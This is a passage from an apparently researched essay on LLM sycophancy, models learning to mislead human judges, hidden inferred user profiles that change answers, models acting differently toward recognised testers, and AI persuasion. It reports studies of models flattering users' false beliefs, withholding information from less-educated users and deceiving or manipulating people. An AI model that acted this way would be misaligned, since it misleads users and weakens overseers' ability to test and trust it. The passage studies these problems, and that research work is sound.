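That preference comes from the people who compare answers. Shapira and colleagues show that a reward model able to represent people's choices exactly gives agreement the higher average score when the log-odds of people choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive on average. Strong preferences therefore count for more than mild ones. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose it only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth because the agreeing answer is outrageous. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so weak training would reduce sycophancy even though people usually preferred agreement.

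People rating answers may favour one that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute to sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues expect more of it when the person who wrote a question also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

They did measure how publicly available reward models score such answers. They added a user's false belief to each question, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On about 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had an LLM write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. On the questions where agreement scored higher, choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy, and on the others it produced less. Corrections scored higher on most questions, but the exceptions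 are common enough to matter if users often bring mistaken beliefs to an assistant.

A developer could subtract points from answers that agree with a false belief. In the tax deadline example, a one-point penalty would keep the agreement rate at 20 per cent. However, the developer needs a detector that can tell agreement from neutrality or tact. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach the LLM to exploit the detector's errors.

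Sycophancy can arise before a model is trained on approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen versions of LLMs from five families, including the base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the claim moved the model towards B. Such claims influenced every base model, and a professor's claim carried more weight than that of a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources.

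The tendency to give way in conversation came instead from further training. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" to a correct answer, base models mostly kept the answer, but every model with further training dropped it more often than its base model did. Even among the fifth of answers that each released assistant had held most firmly, 6 to 52 per cent changed, although the user had given no reason. If the user named a wrong alternative at this point, the trained models adopted it in 61 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the user included the same claim with the original question.

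Some of the tendency to give way to objections appeared before any preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave way most after it learned to imitate example answers, and the preference training that followed made it give way less. In the OLMo 2 family, the model gave way more after every stage. This fits the conclusion of Shapira and colleagues that preference training can either increase or reduce the tendency. But Yao and colleagues worked mainly with small models, took a single letter as the answer and allowed only one objection, so models that reason at length might behave differently.

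They also found a fault in the usual test for sycophancy, which counts how often a model changes its answer. Later training made all the models much firmer, meaning they gave their first choice a far larger lead over the alternatives. A firmer model changes its answer less even if it gives the user's claim as much weight as before, and it is also harder to correct when it is wrong. A developer who used the count as a safety test could mistake a firmer model for one that gives users' claims less weight.

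All these experiments concern training that uses a model of human approval. They don't show that the finished LLM, when it answers, represents what its judge believes, since it may just have learned to agree. The audit argument applies either way, because training has already fitted the answers to the people who will check them.

### Do judges become easier to fool?

A tester can fairly easily detect an agreeable assistant by stating a false belief and checking whether the assistant goes along with it. Wrong answers that convince people who had no opinion beforehand are a bigger concern for auditors.

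Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure this. They trained one LLM to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering experiments used reward models based on human judgements. In the programming experiment, they rewarded the LLM when its program passed the two easiest of the available tests, to imitate how people check code. They then paid 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience to judge the results, allowing up to three minutes per question and ten per program.

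| Experiment | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the experiments. The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and invented more believable evidence. The judges did worse even though they spent as much time as before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less.

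These figures match the pattern in the transport example, where approvals rose sharply and quality hardly improved, but faulty code may have produced them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected and repeated one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. The effect may still exist, because they repeated only that experiment and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the numbers in the table are not a reliable estimate of its size.

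*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after training on human feedback, more than 80 per cent of an LLM's answers got the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 per cent. On one test, all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured became substantially more common, including empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On a test of political neutrality, the four rose by about 4 to 10 per cent. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to honesty, though these results concern the language of the answers and don't show how many people came to believe something false.

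Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

### Ways to make the check independent again

Adding judges works well when they make different mistakes. In the transport example, a design from the first machine that passed two panels would have almost a 99 per cent chance of being good if the panels erred independently. But the second machine exploits flaws that its judges overlook, and if people in general overlook them, the second panel will approve the same bad designs as the first. The chance that an approved design from the second machine is good then stays at about 61 per cent, however many panels the city hires.

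Engineers can avoid shared human weaknesses by using checks that don't depend on human judgement. They can build a short trial line and time the trains, run a program against a set of tests, or use software to verify each step of a mathematical proof. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a reward tracks correctness, any tilt towards agreement reflects an error in the check, not what people like.

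Yet a mechanical check also loses its independence if the machine has trained on it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model learned to write programs that passed two easy tests, and some of its wrong programs then also passed every test the human judges wrote. If the result holds up despite the doubts about the code, the judges' tests missed the faults because they resembled the tests used in training. Engineers would need tests that catch different kinds of fault from those the training tests catch.

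Transport is also an unusually favourable case, as a reader commenting on Kumar and Garrabrant's argument observed. Engineers can measure travel time and reliability without asking anybody's opinion, but no instrument measures whether a neighbourhood has become a better place to live. Some of a design's goals can be stated only in terms of what people want, and engineers still depend on human judgement for those.

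Researchers have also tried to bypass the machine's answers by reading its internal state. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) uses a simple classifier, called a probe, to look for patterns of activity inside an LLM that indicate the truth even when its answer is false. A probe does not depend on how convincing the answer is, but somebody still has to train it and decide whether it works. Wen and colleagues tried a type of probe that had almost perfectly detected an LLM deliberately trained to write sabotaged code, and it did little better than chance on their own models' mistakes. Their models may not have contained the information that the answers were wrong, in which case no probe could have found it.

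Another reader of the original argument suggested testing whether a machine can cope with flawed approval by deliberately making the flaws worse. Engineers would treat ordinary human judgement as the truth and train the machine on a distorted version of it, perhaps from judges who saw each plan without its safety chapter. If the resulting designs still avoided anything that fully informed judges would call terrible, the method would have withstood at least that much distortion. The test would be an easy way to expose a fragile method, but engineers can only remove information they know about, and in the real case they worry about flaws that none of their judges would notice. The reader therefore asked for plausible stories of how approval might lead to catastrophe, so that engineers could choose the right distortions.

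A related suggestion is for the machine to consider many models of what people want, each of which fits the judgements it has seen. It would then choose a design that is probably good given its uncertainty about which model is right. One model would describe what people approve of, and with luck another would describe what they really want. A design that exploited the judges' blind spots would do badly on the second model.

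This works only if the model of people's real wants keeps a reasonable probability, and the judges' mistakes count against it. Suppose they misjudge five designs out of 100. A perfect model of their approval predicts all 100 verdicts with certainty. A perfect model of their real wants, which allows for a 5 per cent error rate, can account for five of the verdicts only as mistakes. If the two models start out equally likely, Bayes' rule puts the odds of the model of real wants at roughly one in 400 million, so a machine that weighted its models by probability would give it almost no weight.

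The machine could instead look for a design that is acceptable under every reasonable model, however improbable the model. It could also use half of the models to choose a design and the other half to test it. Some good designs will be rejected because they fail under one mistaken model. That may be fine for a transport system, which has to be adequate and safe but not the best possible. The method still needs at least one model that rules out any design that conflicts with what people really want, and the engineers have no direct way to check that they have included one.

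Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models doesn't solve the whole problem. Engineers who see a flaw in a design reject it, debug the system and try again. This removes only the flaws they notice, so the process gradually favours systems whose flaws they can't see, even if none of the systems contains information about people. Judges who approve 10 per cent of bad designs have a 90 per cent chance of approving at least one of 22 bad designs, so a system that never produces a good design is likely to pass eventually if its engineers keep trying.

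They consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a machine that models its judges, because it acts less often. Engineers reject a system now and then, while a machine with a model of their approval can test every option it considers against that model. This is a difference of degree. Shapira and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of several answers without changing the LLM, and sycophancy still rose on the questions where the scores favoured agreement. Engineers can limit the damage by keeping some tests that they never use for debugging and by recording how many versions failed before one passed.

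## How a hidden picture of the user makes behaviour harder to predict

Even a test that engineers hold back shows only how a system responds to the people who run the test. If the system adjusts its answers to whoever seems to be asking, its output depends on what it infers about the user as well as on the request. Suppose the company behind the freelancer's assistant asks an accountant to check it. He types a question about deducting the cost of a home office and gets a careful answer with all the exceptions, so he approves the assistant. The freelancer types the same question in a chat where she has mentioned leaving school at sixteen, and she gets two cheerful sentences with no exceptions, an answer the accountant never saw.

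A system can form a hidden picture of the user without a stored profile. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. An LLM may infer that the user is French and give the rate for the euro. Most users would welcome that inference, but nothing on the screen tells them that the LLM has made it.

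### Finding the user inside the model

An LLM turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, for signs of the user's age, gender, education and social class. They had no suitable set of real conversations, so they had LLMs play users with given traits and generated 13,900 conversations. After each one they added "I think the age of this user is", or the same phrase with another trait, and recorded the 5,120 activations at the last word.

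They then trained linear probes on these activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the probability is high for, say, adolescents and low for everybody else. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 98 per cent of the time for age, 97 for social class, 96 for education and 94 for gender.

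A probe might read a trait that plays no part in the chatbot's answers. To test whether the traits affected the answers, Chen and colleagues altered the activations while the chatbot was answering, pushing them in the direction that a probe associated with one kind of user. They asked 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and had GPT-4 match each of two answers to the setting that produced it. GPT-4 matched them correctly on 80 to 93 per cent of questions, depending on the trait. A second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's own message without the added phrase, read the traits slightly less accurately, but using them to alter the activations raised the success rate to between 93 and 100 per cent.

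Some of the changes affected more than tone. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights.

The reading accuracies alone are weak evidence that a chatbot has a model of its user. If an invented child talks about homework, a program that only counts words could guess the child's age. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input already achieve, and a ceiling, the best score anyone could get from the whole input. If the floor were 95 per cent and the ceiling 99, a probe scoring 97 would have closed half the gap. Garg re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that the text itself largely explained some of their results. Chen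 and colleagues had noted that accuracy generally rose in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes were reading more than the raw text. The steering experiment is better evidence, because the answers changed while the text stayed the same.

A probe may also be detecting a topic in the conversation rather than a trait of the user. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, guarded against this by including other people in their training prompts, as when a user says that she is poor and her neighbour is rich. They then applied the probes to users who had mentioned only their jobs. In the three largest of their four models, the gender reading closely followed the real share of women in each occupation, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87. A nurse and an engineer would therefore start with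 different gender readings, even if neither had mentioned their gender.

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce argue that, for a probe meant to predict an LLM's behaviour, the user's real gender matters less than the gender implied by the LLM's answers, which they call a revealed belief. In one test they asked Llama-3.1-8B to write an imaginary encyclopedia entry and an obituary for the user, and noted the gender used in each.

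Choi and colleagues trained a second LLM, the decoder, to answer plain questions about another LLM's activations, such as what nationality it assumes the user has. On real conversations, the decoder named the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when they asked Llama directly. It matched the revealed belief 73 per cent of the time. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder named the actual gender in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 26 per cent when they asked the model an open question and 6 per cent when they asked a multiple-choice one. They suspect that asking an LLM what it assumes about its user may become less reliable as models become more capable.

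### How answers vary with the apparent user

The freelancer example is invented, but researchers have measured the pattern it illustrates. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that every model it tested performed worse to some degree for users who seemed less educated or less fluent in English, and worst for those who seemed both. Performance dropped much less for foreign users with more formal education. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, also withheld information from less educated users more often. The paper suggests that training on human preferences may contribute.

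How a system learns about the user can affect its answers as much as what it learns. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health question put to Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model answered "yes" when it knew nothing about the user. When users stated their gender, it answered "no" to men, women and non-binary people. When they gave a name instead, it said "yes" only to those with men's names, and when it had a history of earlier chats, it said "yes" to everybody. Doctors had checked that the right answers to the medical questions did not depend on who was asking. A tester who used only stated genders would have found no difference between men and women, while one who used only names would have found a difference that did not appear with chat histories.

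Across the study, answers under different cues were strongly correlated, but the gaps between groups varied enough to change conclusions about bias. Openly stated traits tended to produce larger gaps than subtler cues.

A model can also refuse to use a trait when a user states it but still respond to clues about it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 declined more than 98 per cent of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. They then added favourite sports to the part of the prompt that holds remembered facts about the user, and asked the model to choose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female one. It recommended the male job in 82.7 per cent of cases when the sports were associated with men and, according to the paper's text, in 62.5 per cent when they were associated with women. The caption of the paper's chart suggests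 that the second figure counts the female jobs instead, which would make the shift much larger. Either way, a tester who saw only the refusals would have wrongly concluded that the user's gender did not affect the model's career advice.

### Memory and agreement

Training on human approval can make an assistant agree too readily with anyone. Memory can make it agree more with some users than with others, because it gives the assistant each user's views to agree with. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 users and compared how models answered with and without those chats as context. They measured how readily a model affirmed what the user said and how far its answers reflected the user's outlook.

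Affirmation tended to rise when the models had any context, and it rose most when they had a memory profile, a condensed description of the user. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the increase was 45 per cent. Answers moved towards the user's outlook only when the model could infer that outlook correctly, so this harm depended on accurate modelling of the user. However, some models also became more agreeable when the added context was synthetic and came from no user. Part of the effect must therefore come from the length of the conversation, whatever it says about the person.

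The study had 38 users, too few to show how large the effect is for people in general. But it gives developers a reason to distrust sycophancy tests that begin with an empty chat, because an assistant with memory starts a regular user's chats with information about her already in context.

### The burden on testers

Ten inferred traits with three possible values each produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different user profiles, so a complete test would have to run every prompt with each profile.

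Weeber and colleagues tested only ten personas, and gave each a single trait because testing the combinations was "computationally infeasible". They put 1,666 questions to seven models, using six kinds of cue, five variants of each cue and three samples per prompt, which produced about 10.5 million answers. Testing 59,049 personas in the same way would have required about 62 billion answers.

If each trait shifted the answers independently of the others, testers would need only one baseline user and two variations for each trait, or 21 users per prompt. But the poorest answers in *LLM Targeted Underperformance* went to people with two disadvantages at once. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) found an internal signal in five LLMs that tracked changes in recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. When a conversation contained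 several clues about the user, the internal signals largely combined, but the changes in the output did not simply add up. Testing one trait at a time may therefore fail to predict the answers people get, since everyone has several traits.

Random sampling is a better shortcut for common faults. If one kind of user in a thousand gets a dangerous answer, testers need about 3,000 randomly chosen users to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one who gets it. That is feasible for a few important prompts. If only one combination of traits triggers the fault, they would have to try nearly all 59,049 combinations.

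Invented users may also fail to trigger behaviour that real users do. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude 280 user identities through Claude Code, a programming tool that puts the user's email address where the model can read it. The identities included well-known AI researchers, celebrities and ordinary Americans. With the AI researchers, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5 points less confident and 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

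These shifts are mostly small, and Zhong and colleagues don't consider them obviously harmful in the situations they tried. They still complicate testing, because AI safety researchers are among the people most likely to be checking a model's behaviour, and they made up eight of the ten identities with the largest overall shifts but only 23 of the 280 tested. Reading the model's reasoning would reveal little, since it mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. When the researchers compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several developers, 22 reported less confidence to her, and the difference was statistically significant for 16.

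### Letting users see and correct the picture

If testers can't try every kind of user, each user could check the system's model of her. Since the 1990s the computer scientist Judy Kay has argued for "scrutable" user models, which people can inspect and correct. In the systems she meant, the user model was an explicit record that the program read, much like SAMI's entries on its students. If a student changed such an entry, the program would use the new version next time.

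Chatbots with a memory now commonly let users read and delete the notes the chatbot saves about them. These controls don't cover what the chatbot infers anew in each conversation.

Chen and colleagues tried to show users the inference itself. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, displays the user's apparent age, gender, education and social class beside the chat, with a confidence percentage for each. The readings start at "unknown" and change during the conversation. A user who sees a mistake can set a trait to 100 or 0 per cent, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer using the steering method described above. Nineteen people tried it, most of them students or researchers with a scientific or technical background. They liked seeing the readings, which helped them expose biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control.

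Giving people a sense of control over a model is easier than giving them control. In an experiment reported in *Neural transparency*, 80 people designed chatbots, and some of them saw a display of the personality traits that their instructions had activated inside the model. The display showed the chatbot's traits, not the user's. It increased people's trust but did not change how they revised their designs.

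Correcting the chatbot's picture of the user may also fail to improve its answers. In the Hawaii example, if the chatbot had mistaken a low-income user for a rich one and she corrected it, it could then tell her, falsely, that there were no direct flights. The fault here lies in how the chatbot uses her income, and an accurate profile would give her a worse answer.

### Is the displayed profile the one in use?

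When a program keeps a record like SAMI's, users can see the same entries that it consults. A dashboard for an LLM shows a second system's estimate of the LLM's picture of the user, which can differ from the picture the LLM uses.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, measured one source of disagreement. They trained probes on prompts in which users openly stated their traits, then tested them on natural conversations, where the right answer was whatever the LLM had inferred about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99 on new prompts with stated traits but 0.43 on the natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on those conversations. Holmov and colleagues suspect that other work relying on artificial clues, including TalkTuner, has the same weakness. A dashboard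 could therefore do very well in its developers' tests and still mislead its users.

The correction may also fail to reach the part of the model that shapes the answers. Choi and colleagues built one decoder that read a single middle layer of the LLM and another that read every layer. Both could often identify what the LLM had inferred about the user. But when the researchers adjusted the activations until the single-layer decoder's output showed a new trait, the LLM's behaviour changed much less than that output. A user with a dashboard built on that decoder would see her correction accepted but keep getting much the same answers. The decoder that read every layer gave much better control.

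Correcting one trait in a model's picture of its user can also change others. Holmov and colleagues compressed what an LLM infers about its user into 128 numbers that they could read and rewrite. Rewriting one trait in Llama changed its answers about that trait 78 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the usual way of steering. It also changed 37 per cent of its answers about other traits. A woman who corrected her apparent income might unknowingly change her apparent education. Changing a user's apparent intentions also made the model more or less willing to answer the same request.

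All these displays show only traits that somebody thought to look for. TalkTuner covers four, and Holmov and colleagues used thirteen. None of them would show that the freelancer tends to accept the first option when she is frightened, the trait she would most want to know about. Choi and colleagues' decoder takes questions in ordinary language and did reasonably well on some traits it wasn't trained on, but a user still has to know what to ask.

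Outsiders could check a displayed profile against the system's behaviour. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) presents UMPeek, a method that uses the choices a system makes for a user to infer what it has retained about her, without access to its records. When a response has several possible explanations, UMPeek uses follow-up questions to decide between them. An auditor might use a similar method to find traits that affect the answers but don't appear in the displayed profile. A stranger with access to the user's assistant could also use it to learn her secrets. The paper found that defences that weaken the influence of retained information can also remove useful personalisation.

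### When variation serves the user

Much of this variation is what people want from an assistant that knows them. A child and a doctor who ask how vaccines work should get different explanations. Zhou and colleagues' coding agent, which did far better with a partner that modelled the user, would be worse if it treated all its users alike. Variation can also make an assistant more predictable to the person using it. Someone in Paris who always gets prices in euros is surprised less often than she would be by an assistant that ignored where she lived. But the developer, the auditor and the other users lose the ability to predict what she will be told.

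Defenders of personalisation are therefore right that a difference between two answers doesn't prove a fault. Choi and colleagues suggest asking whether a fully informed user would endorse the difference. A traveller on a tight budget would probably be happy to see the cheapest flights first, but she would object to being told falsely that there are no direct flights.

Testers can check part of that by requiring the facts to stay the same across users while allowing the order, vocabulary and examples to vary. This would catch the false statement about flights. It would catch omissions less well, because a shorter answer for a beginner leaves things out on purpose, and someone must decide which exceptions to the home-office rule she can do without. Where experts can say in advance that the user's identity is irrelevant, as the doctors did for Weeber and colleagues' medical questions, any consistent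 difference between groups is a defect. Career advice is harder to test because good advice depends on the person, so testers must separate what the user has said she wants from what the model assumes people like her want.

Developers can also remove a trait's influence instead of displaying the trait. Yan and colleagues suppressed the internal signal for one demographic clue, which often worked better than instructing the model to ignore demographics and caused little loss on general ability tests. Whether they could remove one trait and leave the others intact depended heavily on the model and the trait. A developer who wanted an assistant to ignore a user's gender but still use their age would have to test that combination separately in each new model.

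## How a model of a person can be used to steer that person

The assistant's model of the freelancer includes her tendency to accept the first option when she is frightened. The assistant can use this to predict what she will do if a warning about fines appears above a list of tax advisers. It can also choose which adviser to list first and whether to show her the warning.

People use theory of mind to plan changes in what others think, feel and do, as well as to make predictions. In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue that psychologists have concentrated too much on prediction. They compare this to thinking that the main use of knowing how to cook is to guess what will come out of the kitchen.

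In one example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck and wrongly believes it is in the north car park. His friend Grace knows that it has moved to the south one, and has noticed that Harold uses the south door only on days when the truck is in the south car park. She can use the door he chooses to predict where he will go, but urging him to use the south door wouldn't change where he goes, because he would walk out of it and turn north. To steer him, she has to know that his wish for lunch and his belief about the truck together cause his choice. She can then change the belief, for instance by telling him to look out of the south window.

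Now suppose Grace doesn't want their officemate Luke to find the truck. She announces that there are free T-shirts in the south car park. Both men believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only Harold goes. Grace has used a difference in what the two men want to send Harold to the car park without sending Luke.

Planning of this kind takes more work than prediction, because the planner has to search for an action that will cause an otherwise unlikely outcome. Ho and colleagues point out that people often influence each other by habit instead. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may use it more often without thinking about why he likes it. The simplest forms of reinforcement learning also repeat whatever earned a reward, so a chatbot could pick up such habits.

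Mind-reading and influence can also drive each other. The biologists Krebs and Dawkins described this in 1984 as an arms race between animals. If an animal learns that bared teeth signal a bite and retreats when it sees them, its rival can get its way by baring its teeth without biting. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar escalation in conversation. A deceiver thinks one order of belief deeper than the target, and a target who wants to catch the deceiver has to work out what the deceiver wants her to believe. People can manage deeper nesting, but the paper cites behavioural models in which they mostly use one or two orders.

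### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion changes what people believe or choose by giving them reasons they can weigh for themselves. Saad and colleagues define deception as intentionally leading someone to form or keep a belief the deceiver thinks is false, to advance the deceiver's own goal. Manipulation influences people in ways that bypass their judgement or exploit its weaknesses. An adviser who tells the freelancer her real deadline and offers to help her meet it is persuading her. If he says nobody else could file her return in time, knowing that others could, he is deceiving her. If he waits until she is frightened and then makes sure his name is the first she sees, he is manipulating her.

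Someone can deceive another person using only true statements. Suppose the adviser lists two real advantages of his service and leaves out a free service that would suit her better. He wants her to conclude that his service is her best choice, which he believes is false, so he is deceiving her under the definition above. The definition is harder to apply when nobody intends the false belief. An LLM trained to win arguments may state falsehoods because they helped it win during training. Whether that counts as deception depends on whether it makes sense to say that the LLM has beliefs and intentions, but the person it misleads is no better off either way.

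The line between persuasion and manipulation is just as hard to draw when a true and relevant warning frightens someone. The freelancer would want to know about the fine, but she takes the first option because she is afraid of it. In the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of communication, as Ward explains it, a speaker who means something intends the listener to recognise what the speaker is trying to do. This suggests testing whether an influence still works once the person recognises its purpose. An adviser's warning about a fine still works if the freelancer sees that he wants her to act in time. The order of the list probably affects her only while she doesn't notice it. The test isn't perfect, since advertising influences many people who know that it is advertising. Lawmakers who ban manipulative AI systems also have to decide where to draw the line.

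Grace's story about the T-shirts shows that a person can deceive someone without manipulating them. It is reasonable for Harold to believe a friend, so she exploits no weakness in his judgement when she deceives him. According to Ho and colleagues, whether he forgives her will depend on whether he accepts that she was trying to help. The adviser who arranges the list does the reverse, manipulating the freelancer without giving her any false beliefs.

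Deceiving people on purpose requires some theory of mind, as Keller and Eisenmann note, but persuading them may not. Most persuasion experiments count any change of opinion, so their scores don't show whether an AI system gave people good reasons, misled them or exploited a weakness.

### Does a persuader need to know the person's mind?

If people steer each other by modelling each other's minds, a system that models people better should be better at steering them. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test whether LLMs can plan how to steer someone by modelling that person's mind.

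A persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals, for example on how to regulate AI. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, which makes nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. The target initially prefers a second proposal, and would choose the third if it knew all the facts. The persuader is not allowed to lie, and can win only by disclosing a particular two of the four missing facts and withholding the other two.

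The target was a bot that always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned values and what it knew. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A persuader who disclosed n facts at random, possibly repeating some, would win with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both facts that lose the game. The part in square brackets is the chance of including both facts that win it, given that the losing ones have been avoided. The result is highest at six disclosures, at 7.5 per cent, so a persuader can't win often by saying a lot.

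In about half of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview won 78 per cent of these, and human persuaders won 22 per cent. In the other games, the persuader had to find out by asking. People won 29 per cent of these, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview, which did not do significantly better than chance. In its first message, o1-preview disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people, and it asked fewer questions. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences didn't help. When Moore and colleagues made it choose on each turn between asking and disclosing, it won 80 per cent of games, though they ran only 20 such games.

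Real people are less rigid than this bot. In a sequel, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's later model o3 on the bot and then on people. Some people played a role with assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing accordingly. Others chose according to their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. The table shows how often the persuader won.

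| Target | Persuader | Target's mind hidden | Target's mind shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the bot, o3 almost always failed unless it could see what the target knew and wanted. It persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, even without that information. It also asked them very little, averaging 0.4 questions about what they knew or wanted in the games with assigned values. Moore and colleagues then worked out what the bot would have chosen after the same conversations. When o3 couldn't see the target's knowledge and wants, it persuaded people in 51 per cent of the games but would have persuaded the bot in 2 per cent.

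Part of the difference is that people are cooperative. They volunteered information, and they may have been willing to go along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the bot always stuck to its earlier choice. People who were assigned values almost never chose worse than the bot would have, and in 19 per cent of games they chose better. But o3 also used appeals that would have had no effect on the bot. In one conversation it seemed to be trying to change what the target valued, by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

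Moore and colleagues conclude that an LLM can persuade people without planning from a model of their minds. They acknowledge that o3 may have failed against the bot for other reasons, such as being generally weak at planning several steps ahead or struggling with such an unhelpful partner. They also suspect, but have not tested, that people would do better than o3 at persuading somebody who thinks carefully about each argument.

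The last row of the table gives only weak support to the opposite view, that knowing the person helps a great deal. o3's success rate rose from 43 per cent (23 games) to 94 per cent (18 games) when it could see people's survey answers. But the researchers had excluded more than half the games in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the values in the survey. When they relaxed this rule, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

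### Personal data or more information?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared personalisation with other ways of making LLMs persuasive, testing 19 LLMs on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Training an LLM specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and choosing a better prompt made it up to 27 per cent more so. Tailoring the conversation to the individual and using a larger model each had a smaller effect than either. The methods that worked did so by getting the LLM to give more information, but they also made its claims less accurate.

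Salvi and colleagues, also in 2025, found that personal data gave an LLM an advantage in debates. Both results can be right, since personal data could make an LLM more persuasive and still matter less than a good prompt. An LLM can also infer a lot about someone from the conversation itself, so an experiment that adds a profile measures only what the profile contributes beyond those inferences.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. They beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions,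 had chosen the issues themselves, and had been paid to prepare for about eight hours. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

The debaters then got eight more hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. But the AI system's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while in the original contest the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited the AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

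These experiments didn't vary what the AI system knew about the listener, so they don't isolate the effect of modelling the individual. But the restricted version could read everything the listener wrote, just as the debaters could, and it did no better than they did. If it understood its listeners better than the debaters did, this gave it no advantage that showed in the results, although short messages may have left it less room to use what it had inferred. The unrestricted system's lead also held for nearly every group of listeners the researchers examined, as one would expect if much the same arguments worked on most people.

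On this evidence, LLMs persuade people in political conversations mostly by quickly producing a lot of relevant material. A rule against keeping profiles would therefore do little to make chatbots less persuasive on average.

### Learning whom to manipulate

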